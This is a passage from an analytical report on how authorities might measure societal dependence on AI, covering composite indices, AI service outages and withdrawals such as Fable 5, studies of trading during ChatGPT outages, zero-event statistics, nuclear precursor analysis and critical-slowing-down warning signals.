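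An authority should publish a table like this for every country, along with:

- the results under other methods of scaling the data and filling in missing figures
- the range of ranks that each country receives when all these choices vary together, and which choice affects its rank most
- the correlation between the index and each component
- the correlation between the index and GDP, in case it mostly measures wealth

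The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* gives rough limits for the correlation between each component and the index. A component with a correlation above 0.95 dominates the index, and one with a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 is barely reflected in it. Outside statisticians could check the index, as they did for the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares how countries govern AI.

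An index can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing. One built from five surveys of AI use would probably be very stable, because the surveys would largely agree, but it would not measure fallback capacity. The OECD handbook therefore puts a sound theory of what the index should measure ahead of any test of its stability.

The authority should also publish the components. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) compares countries' AI capabilities by setting each of five components against the median for 38 countries instead of relying on a total. The components also suggest different remedies for A and B: A needs more staff who can work without AI, while B needs more suppliers and independent checks on its largest supplier.

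## What do outages and forced withdrawals show about dependence?

AI services often fail, and governments have occasionally removed one. None of these interruptions has become a systemic crisis, but each shows how some users cope when AI stops, so researchers can use them as small-scale tests of an indicator. The interruptions also affect people who didn't volunteer for them, which avoids a weakness of planned withdrawals such as the one Oh and colleagues ran.

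### How often AI services fail

Downdetector is a website where people report problems with online services. Its owner, Ookla, analysed 3.7 million American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counts a "high-signal disruption day" when a service receives more than ten times its daily median of reports. According to ComSoc's *Ookla*, an engineering society's summary of the study, four AI services had a combined total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

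Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. The other three services together had 12, at least twice as many as a year earlier, but Claude accounted for most of the overall increase.

Some of Claude's total may reflect its growth. Ookla takes each service's median daily reports over the whole study period, according to nocode.tech, and Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. Suppose a service typically gets 20 reports a day for a year, then gains users and typically gets 300. If its median for the whole period is still about 20, every ordinary day in the second year counts as a disruption, even if the service is as reliable as before. A service that was always popular has a high median, so a disruption has to be very large to count. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*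 gives ChatGPT's median as 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 and 1,166 a year later. A ChatGPT disruption that did count, on 2 December 2025, produced about 68,000 reports.

The disruptions look less severe when measured by their total length. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the interface connecting other companies' software to Claude was available 99.05 per cent of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026, which means about 20 hours of disruption. The institute considers this level of availability substandard for business software.

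A list of outages also leaves out failures in which the service keeps running. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and early 2024. About half involved degraded performance, 36 per cent were failed deployments, and 14.5 per cent were invalid outputs, such as poor or inappropriate answers. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38 per cent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 14 per cent for other cloud services. An authority that wanted to record shared errors as well as outages could not rely on suppliers' monitors to detect those errors.

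### Several suppliers at once

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a chatbot made by SpaceXAI, all failed for some users during the same morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation:

- OpenAI reported a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. It applied a fix 34 minutes later, but had another period of errors afterwards.
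- Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, whose effects ended by 9:16 a.m.
- SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail together. Users also reported problems with Gemini, but Google had not confirmed them.

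If three services are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three will be down together for only about 30 seconds a year. An overlap of even a few minutes is far more than we would expect by chance. But failures may be linked even if the suppliers share no equipment, because demand peaks at similar hours and customers who leave one failing service can overload another.

SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis centre evidently serves other companies. Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause. But according to ComSoc, failures at cloud companies have spread to AI services before. When part of Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, Downdetector received more than 315,000 reports from the United States.

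### The withdrawal of Fable 5

A supplier can also lose permission to offer a working model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order in a letter. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards.

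The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its models other than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed available. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day, as Bove (2026) confirms in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

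A measure of the users' dependence could have predicted how much the withdrawal would disrupt their work, but not this trigger. One study has measured that disruption.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 programmers who used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who had used only Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model available during the suspension. She measured finished work by the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub) that were merged, or added to the project, within seven days.

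The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{change among Fable 5 users})-(\text{change among other programmers})$$

Suppose the merge rate falls by 3 percentage points among Fable 5 users during the suspension, and by 1 point among the others. The estimated effect of losing Fable 5 is then a 2-point fall. The shared 1-point fall might come from a holiday or a change at GitHub. The method assumes the merge rate would have changed equally in both groups if nobody had lost the model.

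Most of the programmers switched models immediately. In pull requests that credited Claude, the share naming Fable 5 fell from 82 per cent to under 1 per cent, and 75 per cent named Opus 4.8 instead. Hua estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The programmers opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. After Fable 5 returned, 27 per cent of the pull requests crediting Claude named it, though limits on its use may partly explain the low share.

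This is good evidence of substitutability. It reveals little about fallback capacity, because the programmers still had other AI models and had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it. The merge rate is also a crude measure. It was already about 93 per cent before the release, and in a sample that Hua checked, the programmer who wrote the pull request had also merged it in 95 per cent of cases. A programmer who worked longer hours during the suspension, or accepted worse code, could have had the same merge rate.

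### ChatGPT outages and share trading

Researchers can measure the effect of shorter interruptions on share trading, because exchanges record every transaction. An outage is a natural experiment because it takes AI away from investors for reasons outside their control, much as a random draw would. This works only if the cause of the outage has nothing to do with trading. If a market panic sent so many people to ChatGPT that it crashed, researchers could mistake the effects of the panic for those of the outage.

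Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the fall. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6 per cent, and Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, at roughly 10 per cent. Trading fell more for companies that had just released news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it. Chong reports that the marked decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage.

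He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, used 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 to study retail investors, the individuals who trade for themselves. Her comparison works like this:

1. Take an outage that overlapped with trading hours. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. and was still down when the market closed at 4 p.m.
2. Divide the overlap into five-minute intervals, which gives 40 for that day.
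3. For each stock, find the same intervals on the previous five trading days. He dropped 15 March because ChatGPT had another outage that day.
4. Compare trading during the outage with trading in the matching intervals, adjusting for recent returns, company size and other differences.

The comparison covers 2,340 stocks and nearly 1.6 million observations. In simplified form, He estimates

$$V_{i,t,p}=\alpha+\beta\,O_{t,p}+\gamma X_{i,t}+\varepsilon_{i,t,p}$$

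where $V_{i,t,p}$ is the retail trading volume in stock $i$ on day $t$ in interval $p$, $O_{t,p}$ is 1 during an outage and 0 otherwise, $X_{i,t}$ stands for the adjustments and $\varepsilon_{i,t,p}$ is the error. The effect of an outage is $\beta$. He estimates it at −0.044, against an average volume of 0.79, which is a fall of 5.6 per cent. Her standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 per cent.

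The paper also tests whether something other than the outages could explain the fall. It identifies causes for 11 of the 21 outages, such as software bugs and power failures at data centres, and none of these had any plausible link to the stock market. Leaving out days with major economic announcements hardly changed the results. When each outage was dated one day earlier as a check, the estimated effect was no longer statistically significant, though it was still negative.

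The 6 per cent fall in trading shows that people were using ChatGPT for financial decisions, whereas surveys rely on what people report about their use. The fall was not a serious loss of an essential function, and some investors may have been better off trading less.

Other findings by He concern shared behaviour, for which the FSB had found no direct indicator. During outages, stocks moved together less, and the part of volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for the part specific to each firm. He concludes that ChatGPT leads investors to similar beliefs, so that their mistakes no longer cancel out. A fall in shared volatility is plausible, but its size is surprising when retail trading fell by so little. The large number of observations does little to make the estimate more reliable, because all the stocks share the same market-wide volatility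 and there were only 21 outages.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the lower volatility differently, as a sign that investors were trading on less information. They also find that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. Both effects could be real. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* proposes a model in which AI improves the information behind trades but also makes traders' errors more alike, so markets become more efficient at first and then less efficient as more people adopt AI. In its data, the gains peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch.

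### Italy's ban in 2023

The earliest long interruption was in Italy, where the data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 for breaking privacy law, making the service unavailable for about four weeks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of the ban that used data on 36,000 GitHub users. The study found no overall change in experienced programmers' productivity, but some slowing of simple tasks such as debugging. *Beyond Code*, which also examines the ban, warns that a short observation period can miss effects on software, because a project goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing.

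Financial analysts seem to have lost more. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italians used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts. The comparison is useful because any news about a company reached both groups.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same team, came closer to testing an indicator. It ranked Italian companies by their exposure to generative AI and found that the more exposed ones lost about 9 per cent of their market value relative to the others during the ban. Lost work could hardly explain a fall that large, since the ban lasted only a few weeks and the chatbot was four months old. Investors may have feared a lasting ban, or other news that month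 may have hurt the same companies. The ranking predicted how investors valued the companies, which is weaker evidence of dependence than a loss of output would be.

### Scoring an indicator across firms

An average effect doesn't show whether an indicator can identify the firms that will suffer most. A single outage can test this, because it hits many firms at once. An authority could run the test as follows:

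1. Before any outage, list the firms that use a particular supplier for essential work. Record the indicator for each, such as the share of that work that cannot resume without AI, and fix the threshold for a warning.
2. Define a serious loss in advance, for example losing more than half of a normal day's essential output.
3. When the supplier fails, compare each firm's output with its output at the same hours on recent days, as He did for stocks.
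4. Count the correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases.

Suppose that 20 firms use the supplier and five suffer a serious loss. The results might be:

| | Serious loss | No serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicator gave a warning** | 4 | 3 |
| **No warning** | 1 | 12 |

The prediction rate is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is 3/15, or 20 per cent. The noise-to-signal ratio is therefore 0.25. Four of the seven firms with a warning, or 57 per cent, suffered a serious loss.

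Picking seven firms at random would include at least four of the five harmed firms about 3 per cent of the time, so this result is probably not luck. But the rates are very uncertain. With only five harmed firms, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the prediction rate runs from 28 to 99 per cent.

The authority could also use the same outage to compare indicators. Suppose a survey had classed 14 of the 20 firms as heavy users of AI, including all five that suffered. Heavy use would have a prediction rate of 100 per cent, but it would also have flagged nine of the 15 firms that did not suffer, giving a false-alarm rate of 60 per cent and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.6. The authority would then have evidence that measuring fallback capacity was more informative than measuring use.

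The choice of firms can distort the score. If the authority added 80 firms that did not use the failed supplier, the outage would harm none of them, and the indicator might correctly give no warning for any. The false-alarm rate would then fall from 20 to about 3 per cent, and the indicator would look excellent mainly because it distinguished customers from non-customers. The list should include only firms that the outage could have harmed.

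One outage cannot show whether the indicator rises before trouble, because it hits every firm on the same day. If the authority adjusts the threshold afterwards, it should test the new one on later outages, preferably at other suppliers and with other firms. Scoring the same 20 firms in ten outages would not provide 200 independent tests. Firms that suffer in the first outage may hire staff or add a second supplier, and if the authority doesn't update their readings, its old warnings will look like false alarms.

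Little data exists for such a test. Downdetector counts complaints about a service but doesn't show which firms lost work. Many financial authorities collect reports of operational incidents, but the FSB found that it is hard to identify the ones involving AI. The authorities would need to ask which AI service failed, for how long, which tasks stopped and whether staff took over.

In a working paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) used the change in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much its investors relied on AI. An authority could similarly use a firm's losses in one outage as an indicator for the next. Their measure, however, describes a company's investors, and the company itself may not use AI at all.

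### From short outages to long ones

A good score in a two-hour outage may not carry over to a two-week one. The interruptions so far have been either short or limited to one supplier:

| Interruption | Length | What users lost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| He's 21 ChatGPT outages, 2023–24 | 16 minutes to 6.5 hours | One supplier's service | Retail trading down about 6% |
| Italy's ban, 2023 | About four weeks | One supplier's service | Fewer forecasts by analysts; little change for experienced programmers |
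| Withdrawal of Fable 5, 2026 | 19 days | One supplier's newest models | No significant change in merged code |
| 3 September 2026 | Up to about 3.5 hours | Some access to three suppliers | None reported |

The 21 outages in He's study total only 35 hours. They also happened when people had built less of their work around AI, so a similar outage could have a larger effect now.

He expects that some investors moved to other AI tools, in which case her estimates understate the effect of losing AI altogether. Qiang Cheng, who co-wrote the first trading study, told Lee that fears of a market shutdown from one tool's failure were "unwarranted because competing tools are available". That is reasonable if one tool fails, but much less so if the competing tools fail too. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic have separated outages at one provider from outages at several, using records for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini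 up to November 2025, according to LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*. An authority should make the same distinction, because only outages at several providers show much about fallback capacity.

People can also postpone work, which makes a short outage look worse than it is. If a team normally processes 100 applications a day, but handles 60 on the day of an outage and 130 the next day, the lasting loss is 10 applications rather than 40. The comparison by He covers only the outage itself, so it would count a purchase as lost even if the investor made it an hour later. The authority should therefore track output for several days after the service returns and record overtime as a cost.

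The opposite error is more dangerous, because some work can wait safely only for a limited time. In an invented example, Firm C uses AI to answer customers' calls and loses 40 per cent of them from the first minute of an outage. Firm D uses AI to check payments for fraud and can hold unchecked payments for 24 hours. In a three-hour outage, C loses calls and D loses nothing, so a warning about D looks like a false alarm. In a three-day outage, C's loss rate stays the same, but after the first day none of D's payments arrives on time.

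If the authority chose its indicator by its score in short outages, it would favour measures that detect firms like C and might discard the one that correctly flagged D. The trading studies show such a delay on a small scale. Trading began to fall markedly after about half an hour, so a researcher who studied only 20-minute outages might have concluded that investors did not rely on ChatGPT.

Collecting data on more short outages wouldn't solve this, because none of them would reach D's limit. The authority could instead ask each firm how long every essential task can wait, check the answers in drills, and score its indicators separately for interruptions of under a day, one to seven days, and longer. So far, only the under-a-day group would contain any real cases of all the main suppliers failing.

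## What else can stand in for crises that have not happened?

No country has yet had a crisis of AI dependence, but chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. That short record is very little evidence of how likely a crisis is, so an authority has to look for other evidence.

### What four years without a crisis can prove

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has never gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three. If an event has not happened in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can be fairly confident that the risk of death is below about 1 per cent.

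The rule comes from a short calculation. If a crisis has probability $p$ each year, the chance of $n$ years in a row without one is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

For four years without a crisis, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.75 crises a year on average. But the rule is a good approximation only for more than about 30 trials. The exact equation gives an upper limit of 53 per cent on the chance of a crisis in any one year, so four quiet years cannot rule out a crisis every other year on average. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent would take about 60 quiet years.

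Treating 40 countries over four years as 160 independent country-years gives a limit of about 2 per cent, which is probably too low because the countries use the same few AI suppliers. If one country escaped a failure, most of the others probably did too. If the 40 countries amounted to four independent groups, there would be 16 observations and the limit would be 17 per cent. Even 17 per cent is optimistic, because people relied on AI much less in 2023 than they do now, so a quiet 2023 is weak evidence about 2027.

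Bayesian statistics offers another way to handle zero events. A researcher starts with a prior, her view of the probability before seeing the data, and updates it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results. After four years without a crisis, a prior that treats every probability as equally likely gives a 17 per cent chance of a crisis next year, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 10 per cent.

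Winkler and colleagues prefer an informative prior, which uses whatever else the researcher knows. Suppose an authority expects a crisis about once in 20 years, and gives that belief as much weight as 20 years of data. Its estimate starts at 5 per cent a year, and four years without a crisis lower it only to 4.2 per cent, because almost all of the estimate still comes from the prior.

They also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. Suppose the authority can protect its hospitals against either a flood, which has a 10 per cent chance each year, or an AI failure that would do the same damage. If its best estimate for the AI failure is 4.2 per cent but it uses the upper limit of 53 per cent, it will deal with the AI failure first and leave patients exposed to the more likely flood. The authority therefore needs better grounds for its estimate, and other kinds of evidence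 can provide some.

### How close an incident came to a disaster

Nuclear regulators also have to judge the risk of an accident that almost never happens. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied precursors, which are smaller incidents that could have led to damage to a reactor's core. As it explains in *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, it calculates one of two figures for each incident:

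- If something set off an emergency, such as a power cut, the NRC calculates the probability that core damage would follow, given what had already failed.
- If a piece of safety equipment was out of order but no emergency occurred, it calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage while the fault lasted.

The NRC generally counts an incident as a precursor if the calculated probability is at least one in a million, though the cut-off is higher for some emergencies. It calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

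*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives examples of both. In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power, shut down automatically and switched to its diesel generators. The NRC put the chance of core damage at four in a million. At the Catawba plant, a fault in the ventilation of a generator room lasted 274 days. Nothing else went wrong during those days, but the NRC still counted the fault as a precursor because the backup generator might not have worked if the plant had needed it. A company has a similar hidden fault if its plan for an AI outage relies on staff who have left.

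An authority could apply the method to AI. Suppose an emergency-call service uses one AI supplier and has three backups: a second supplier, an older rule-based system and human call handlers. When needed, the second supplier fails 10 per cent of the time, the older system fails 20 per cent of the time, and the call handlers cannot cope 5 per cent of the time. Calls go unanswered only if the first supplier and all three backups fail. When the first supplier goes down, the chance of unanswered calls is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. When both suppliers go down together, it is 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 100.

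Adding these probabilities over a year gives an estimate of how often to expect a crisis. If the year had ten outages at the first supplier alone and two at both suppliers, the total is 0.03, or about one crisis every 33 years. This estimate is a better basis for a prior than a guess. Counting outages alone would be misleading, because the two double outages account for two thirds of the risk. The NRC's figures are also uneven. American plants had 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and Hunter reports that two of them made up about 65 per cent of the total risk.

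The weak point is the model behind the probabilities. Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the defences fail independently. If the older system runs in the second supplier's data centre and always fails with it, the chance of unanswered calls after an ordinary outage is five in 1,000 instead of one. The rates are also hard to establish. Even if the call handlers have passed all 20 drills, their failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The calculation also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

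Even the nuclear industry can't fully check its total precursor risk against actual accidents. The two largest precursors each had a probability of at least one in 10,000 of leading to core damage. If they were close to that figure, the total for the ten years was about three in 10,000. If the true risk had been a hundred times as high, ten years without core damage would still have been the most likely result. Precursor analysis is therefore more reliable for showing which defence to repair first than for estimating how likely a crisis is.

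### Crises borrowed from other technologies

Other technologies have already failed on a scale that AI has not. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. These were fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers, but many did essential work. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Organisations with the same fault recovered at very different speeds. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered much sooner.

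An authority could use those differences to find out whether a measure of dependence predicts harm:

1. List organisations that were running CrowdStrike's software the day before.
2. Ask assessors to estimate, from documents written before the failure, what share of each organisation's essential tasks could have resumed within a day without the affected computers. The assessors should not know how the organisation fared, or they may judge Delta's plans more harshly than they would have beforehand.
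3. Compare the estimates with the output each organisation lost over the following week, and choose a threshold.
4. Test that threshold on a failure of a different kind, such as the one in Amazon's cloud in October 2025.

Without step 4, the test would show only that the measure worked for one security program. If the same threshold also worked for a cloud failure, that would give some reason to expect it to work for AI. It could still fail for AI, since even the credit gap was much worse at predicting banking crises before the Second World War than recent ones.

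Unlike in the borrowed cases, a firm that has used AI for years may have nobody left who can do the work. The CrowdStrike failure offers no evidence about this, because airline staff still knew how to do their jobs once technicians had repaired the computers. It also doesn't show how a society would cope with a shared error that goes unnoticed, since a crashed computer is obvious to everyone.

### Crises in a simulation

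An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many actors, such as traders or firms, follow simple rules. Researchers can run it thousands of times to produce as many crises as they need to calculate prediction rates and false-alarm rates. But those rates apply to the model, and the real world may work differently.

*Early warning signs of financial market turmoils* shows how much the choice of model matters. It examines three agent-based models that all explain two well-known facts about share prices: turbulent days tend to cluster, and extreme movements are more common than a bell curve would predict. Yet each model leads to a different warning indicator. One measures information in prices, another how slowly the market recovers from shocks, and the third how investors perceive risk. The study can compare the three on real market data, but nobody could yet do that for AI dependence.

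A small model of AI suppliers has the same weakness. Suppose three suppliers each handle a third of a country's demand, and when one fails, its customers divide equally between the other two, raising each one's load by half. If the modeller assumes that each supplier can handle 40 per cent more than its normal load, the other two also fail and the country has a crisis, but if she assumes 60 per cent, they both keep running. An indicator of supplier concentration would look important under the first assumption and much less so under the second, even though nothing else in the model changed.

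Simulations are better at ruling indicators out than at confirming that they work. If an indicator cannot predict crises in a model built to suit it, with perfect data, it is unlikely to do better with patchy survey data. Before an authority spends years collecting readings, a simulation can also show how many the indicator needs.

### Scoring experts on questions that soon have answers

An authority could also ask experts how likely a crisis is. To find out whether to trust their probabilities, it would first have to ask them about events that happen often enough to check, such as whether, before the end of June, two of the three largest AI suppliers will be down at the same time for more than an hour.

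The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If $f_i$ is the probability that a forecaster gives to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score from always giving the average frequency is harder to beat. If 30 per cent of such events happen, always saying 30 per cent scores 0.21, so an expert who scores 0.15 has shown some skill.

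The Brier score is little use for rare events. Suppose each of 50 questions concerns a disaster with a true probability of 1 per cent. There is a 60 per cent chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said zero every time gets a perfect score and beats one who correctly said 1 per cent. Telling the two forecasters apart would take far more questions than anyone could ask about national crises.

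Forecasters could still help test an indicator. The authority could recruit 200 of them, show the latest readings to a randomly chosen half, and ask all of them which organisations will miss their minimum level of service in the next outage. If the half who saw the readings scored clearly better, the indicator would contain useful information that the forecasters didn't already have. This would be evidence only about short outages. An expert who predicts those well because she understands data centres may know little about how a hospital would manage for two weeks without AI.

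### Slow recovery as a warning

Ecologists and physicists have proposed a warning sign that, in theory, needs no record of earlier crises. It applies to systems with a tipping point, where a small further change in conditions causes a sudden collapse. Such a system behaves like a ball in a bowl that is getting shallower. After each small push the ball rolls back more slowly, until the bowl is flat and the ball doesn't return. This slower recovery is called critical slowing down, and in 2009 Scheffer and colleagues suggested that it might precede sudden changes in systems as different as lakes, the climate and financial markets.

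A simple equation shows what to look for. Let $x_t$ be how far the system is from its normal state at time $t$:

$$x_{t+1}=\varphi x_t+\varepsilon_t$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random shock in each period, with variance $\sigma^2$. The number $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of any disturbance that remains one period later. Because the new shock is unrelated to the current state, the variance of $x$ must satisfy $V=\varphi^2V+\sigma^2$, so

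$$V=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

As the system approaches its tipping point, $\varphi$ rises towards 1.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| What remains of a disturbance of 10 after one period | 5 | 9 |
| What remains after three periods | 1.25 | 7.29 |
| Periods until half of it has gone | 1 | 6.6 |
| Correlation between one reading and the next | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | 1.33 | 5.26 |

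A researcher can therefore look for slowing down without disturbing the system herself. She removes the long-run trend from a series of readings, then calculates the variance and the correlation between successive readings (the autocorrelation) within a window that moves forward through time. To check whether these two measures are rising, she usually calculates Kendall's $\tau$ for each, which is the share of all pairs of values in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It is 1 for a series that always rises and −1 for one that always falls.

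Estimating $\varphi$ takes a lot of data. With 20 readings and a true $\varphi$ of 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.4 either way, which is too wide to distinguish a healthy system from one close to collapse.

The method has worked in at least one large experiment. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added top predators to a lake over three years until its food web changed, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete.

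### Systems that collapsed by chance

Most other evidence comes from history. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how that evidence can mislead. The title refers to a mistake in a Californian criminal trial, which the state's Supreme Court corrected in 1968. The prosecution argued that an innocent person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match it, so the match alone didn't show that the defendant was probably guilty.

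Researchers can make the same mistake when they search history for collapses and then look for warnings before them. Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but 266 of 1,000 populations still collapsed by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than they did in the simulations as a whole, so the method would have appeared to predict many of them.

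A population collapses by chance only after several bad periods in a row. Such a run makes successive readings more alike and moves them far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the argument to any unusually large chance movement, even if no collapse follows.

Some of the best-known evidence for slowing down is open to this objection. A 2008 study found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, but the researchers had chosen those periods because they ended in a change. The lake experiment is stronger because its researchers decided in advance which lake to disturb. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with repeated trials avoid the problem altogether. An authority that studied only the organisations that failed in an AI outage would repeat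 the mistake, so it should collect the same readings from the organisations that coped.

The noise can also cause false warnings. Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, note that the common indicators assume white noise, in which each shock is unrelated to the last. Larger shocks can also cause false warnings. If $\varphi$ stays at 0.5 but the noise variance quadruples, the variance of $x$ rises from 1.33 to 5.33, almost the same as if $\varphi$ had risen to 0.9. A firm's daily output might become more erratic because its AI supplier was having more outages, even if the firm could recover from them as well as before.

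### Results from markets and beehives

Studies of financial markets have found little slowing down. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, examined three American and two European share indices before major crashes. Variance rose before the crashes, but autocorrelation didn't clearly rise before any of them. They attribute this to larger shocks hitting the markets rather than to the markets nearing a tipping point.

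Rising variance could still be a useful warning. Guttal and colleagues found 16 episodes of strongly rising variance in 115 years of the Dow Jones index. They count nine as correct warnings and seven as false alarms. But only five of the nine came before the four major crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. The other four preceded lesser troubles, including what the paper lists as an Israeli oil crisis in 1983. If only the major crashes count, 11 of the 16 warnings were false.

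Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found evidence of slowing down before the crash of October 1987. In the 200 trading days before it, autocorrelation in the S&P 500 share index rose with a $\tau$ of 0.78, a trend that would arise by chance only 4.5 per cent of the time. When they used 500 days instead, the trend reversed ($\tau$ = −0.57). They ran 36 such tests on six data series from four crises, using three indicators and two lengths of data. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, which is about what chance alone would produce.

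Results from other fields are no more encouraging. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) found no such slowing before seizures, and *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) found that the signals differed across seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews cases of sudden change without slowing down and of slowing down without sudden change.

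Critical slowing down can also appear where theory predicts it without providing a usable warning. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied ten honeybee colonies. Five were heavily infested with mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Including survivors allowed the researchers to count false alarms. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, but also in the healthy ones. The AUC for variance was 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes. For autocorrelation, it was 0.48 and 0.38. These values are close to chance (0.5) or worse, though ten hives are too few for precise estimates.

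Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony gradually approaching collapse. With one year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant warning, however often they sampled. In a simulation covering 27 years, the signals took more than four years to become significant, which is too long to help a beekeeper. The best indicator in the real hives was the average temperature, with an AUC of 0.57 or 0.66. For AI dependence too, the level of fallback capacity is probably a better indicator than the pattern of its fluctuations.

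### Recovery time after AI outages

An authority could measure recovery directly, since AI services fail often enough to provide regular disturbances. If organisations took longer and longer to recover from successive, similar outages, they might be losing resilience. This avoids inferring slow recovery from variance, but the results depend heavily on when the authority starts timing the recovery.

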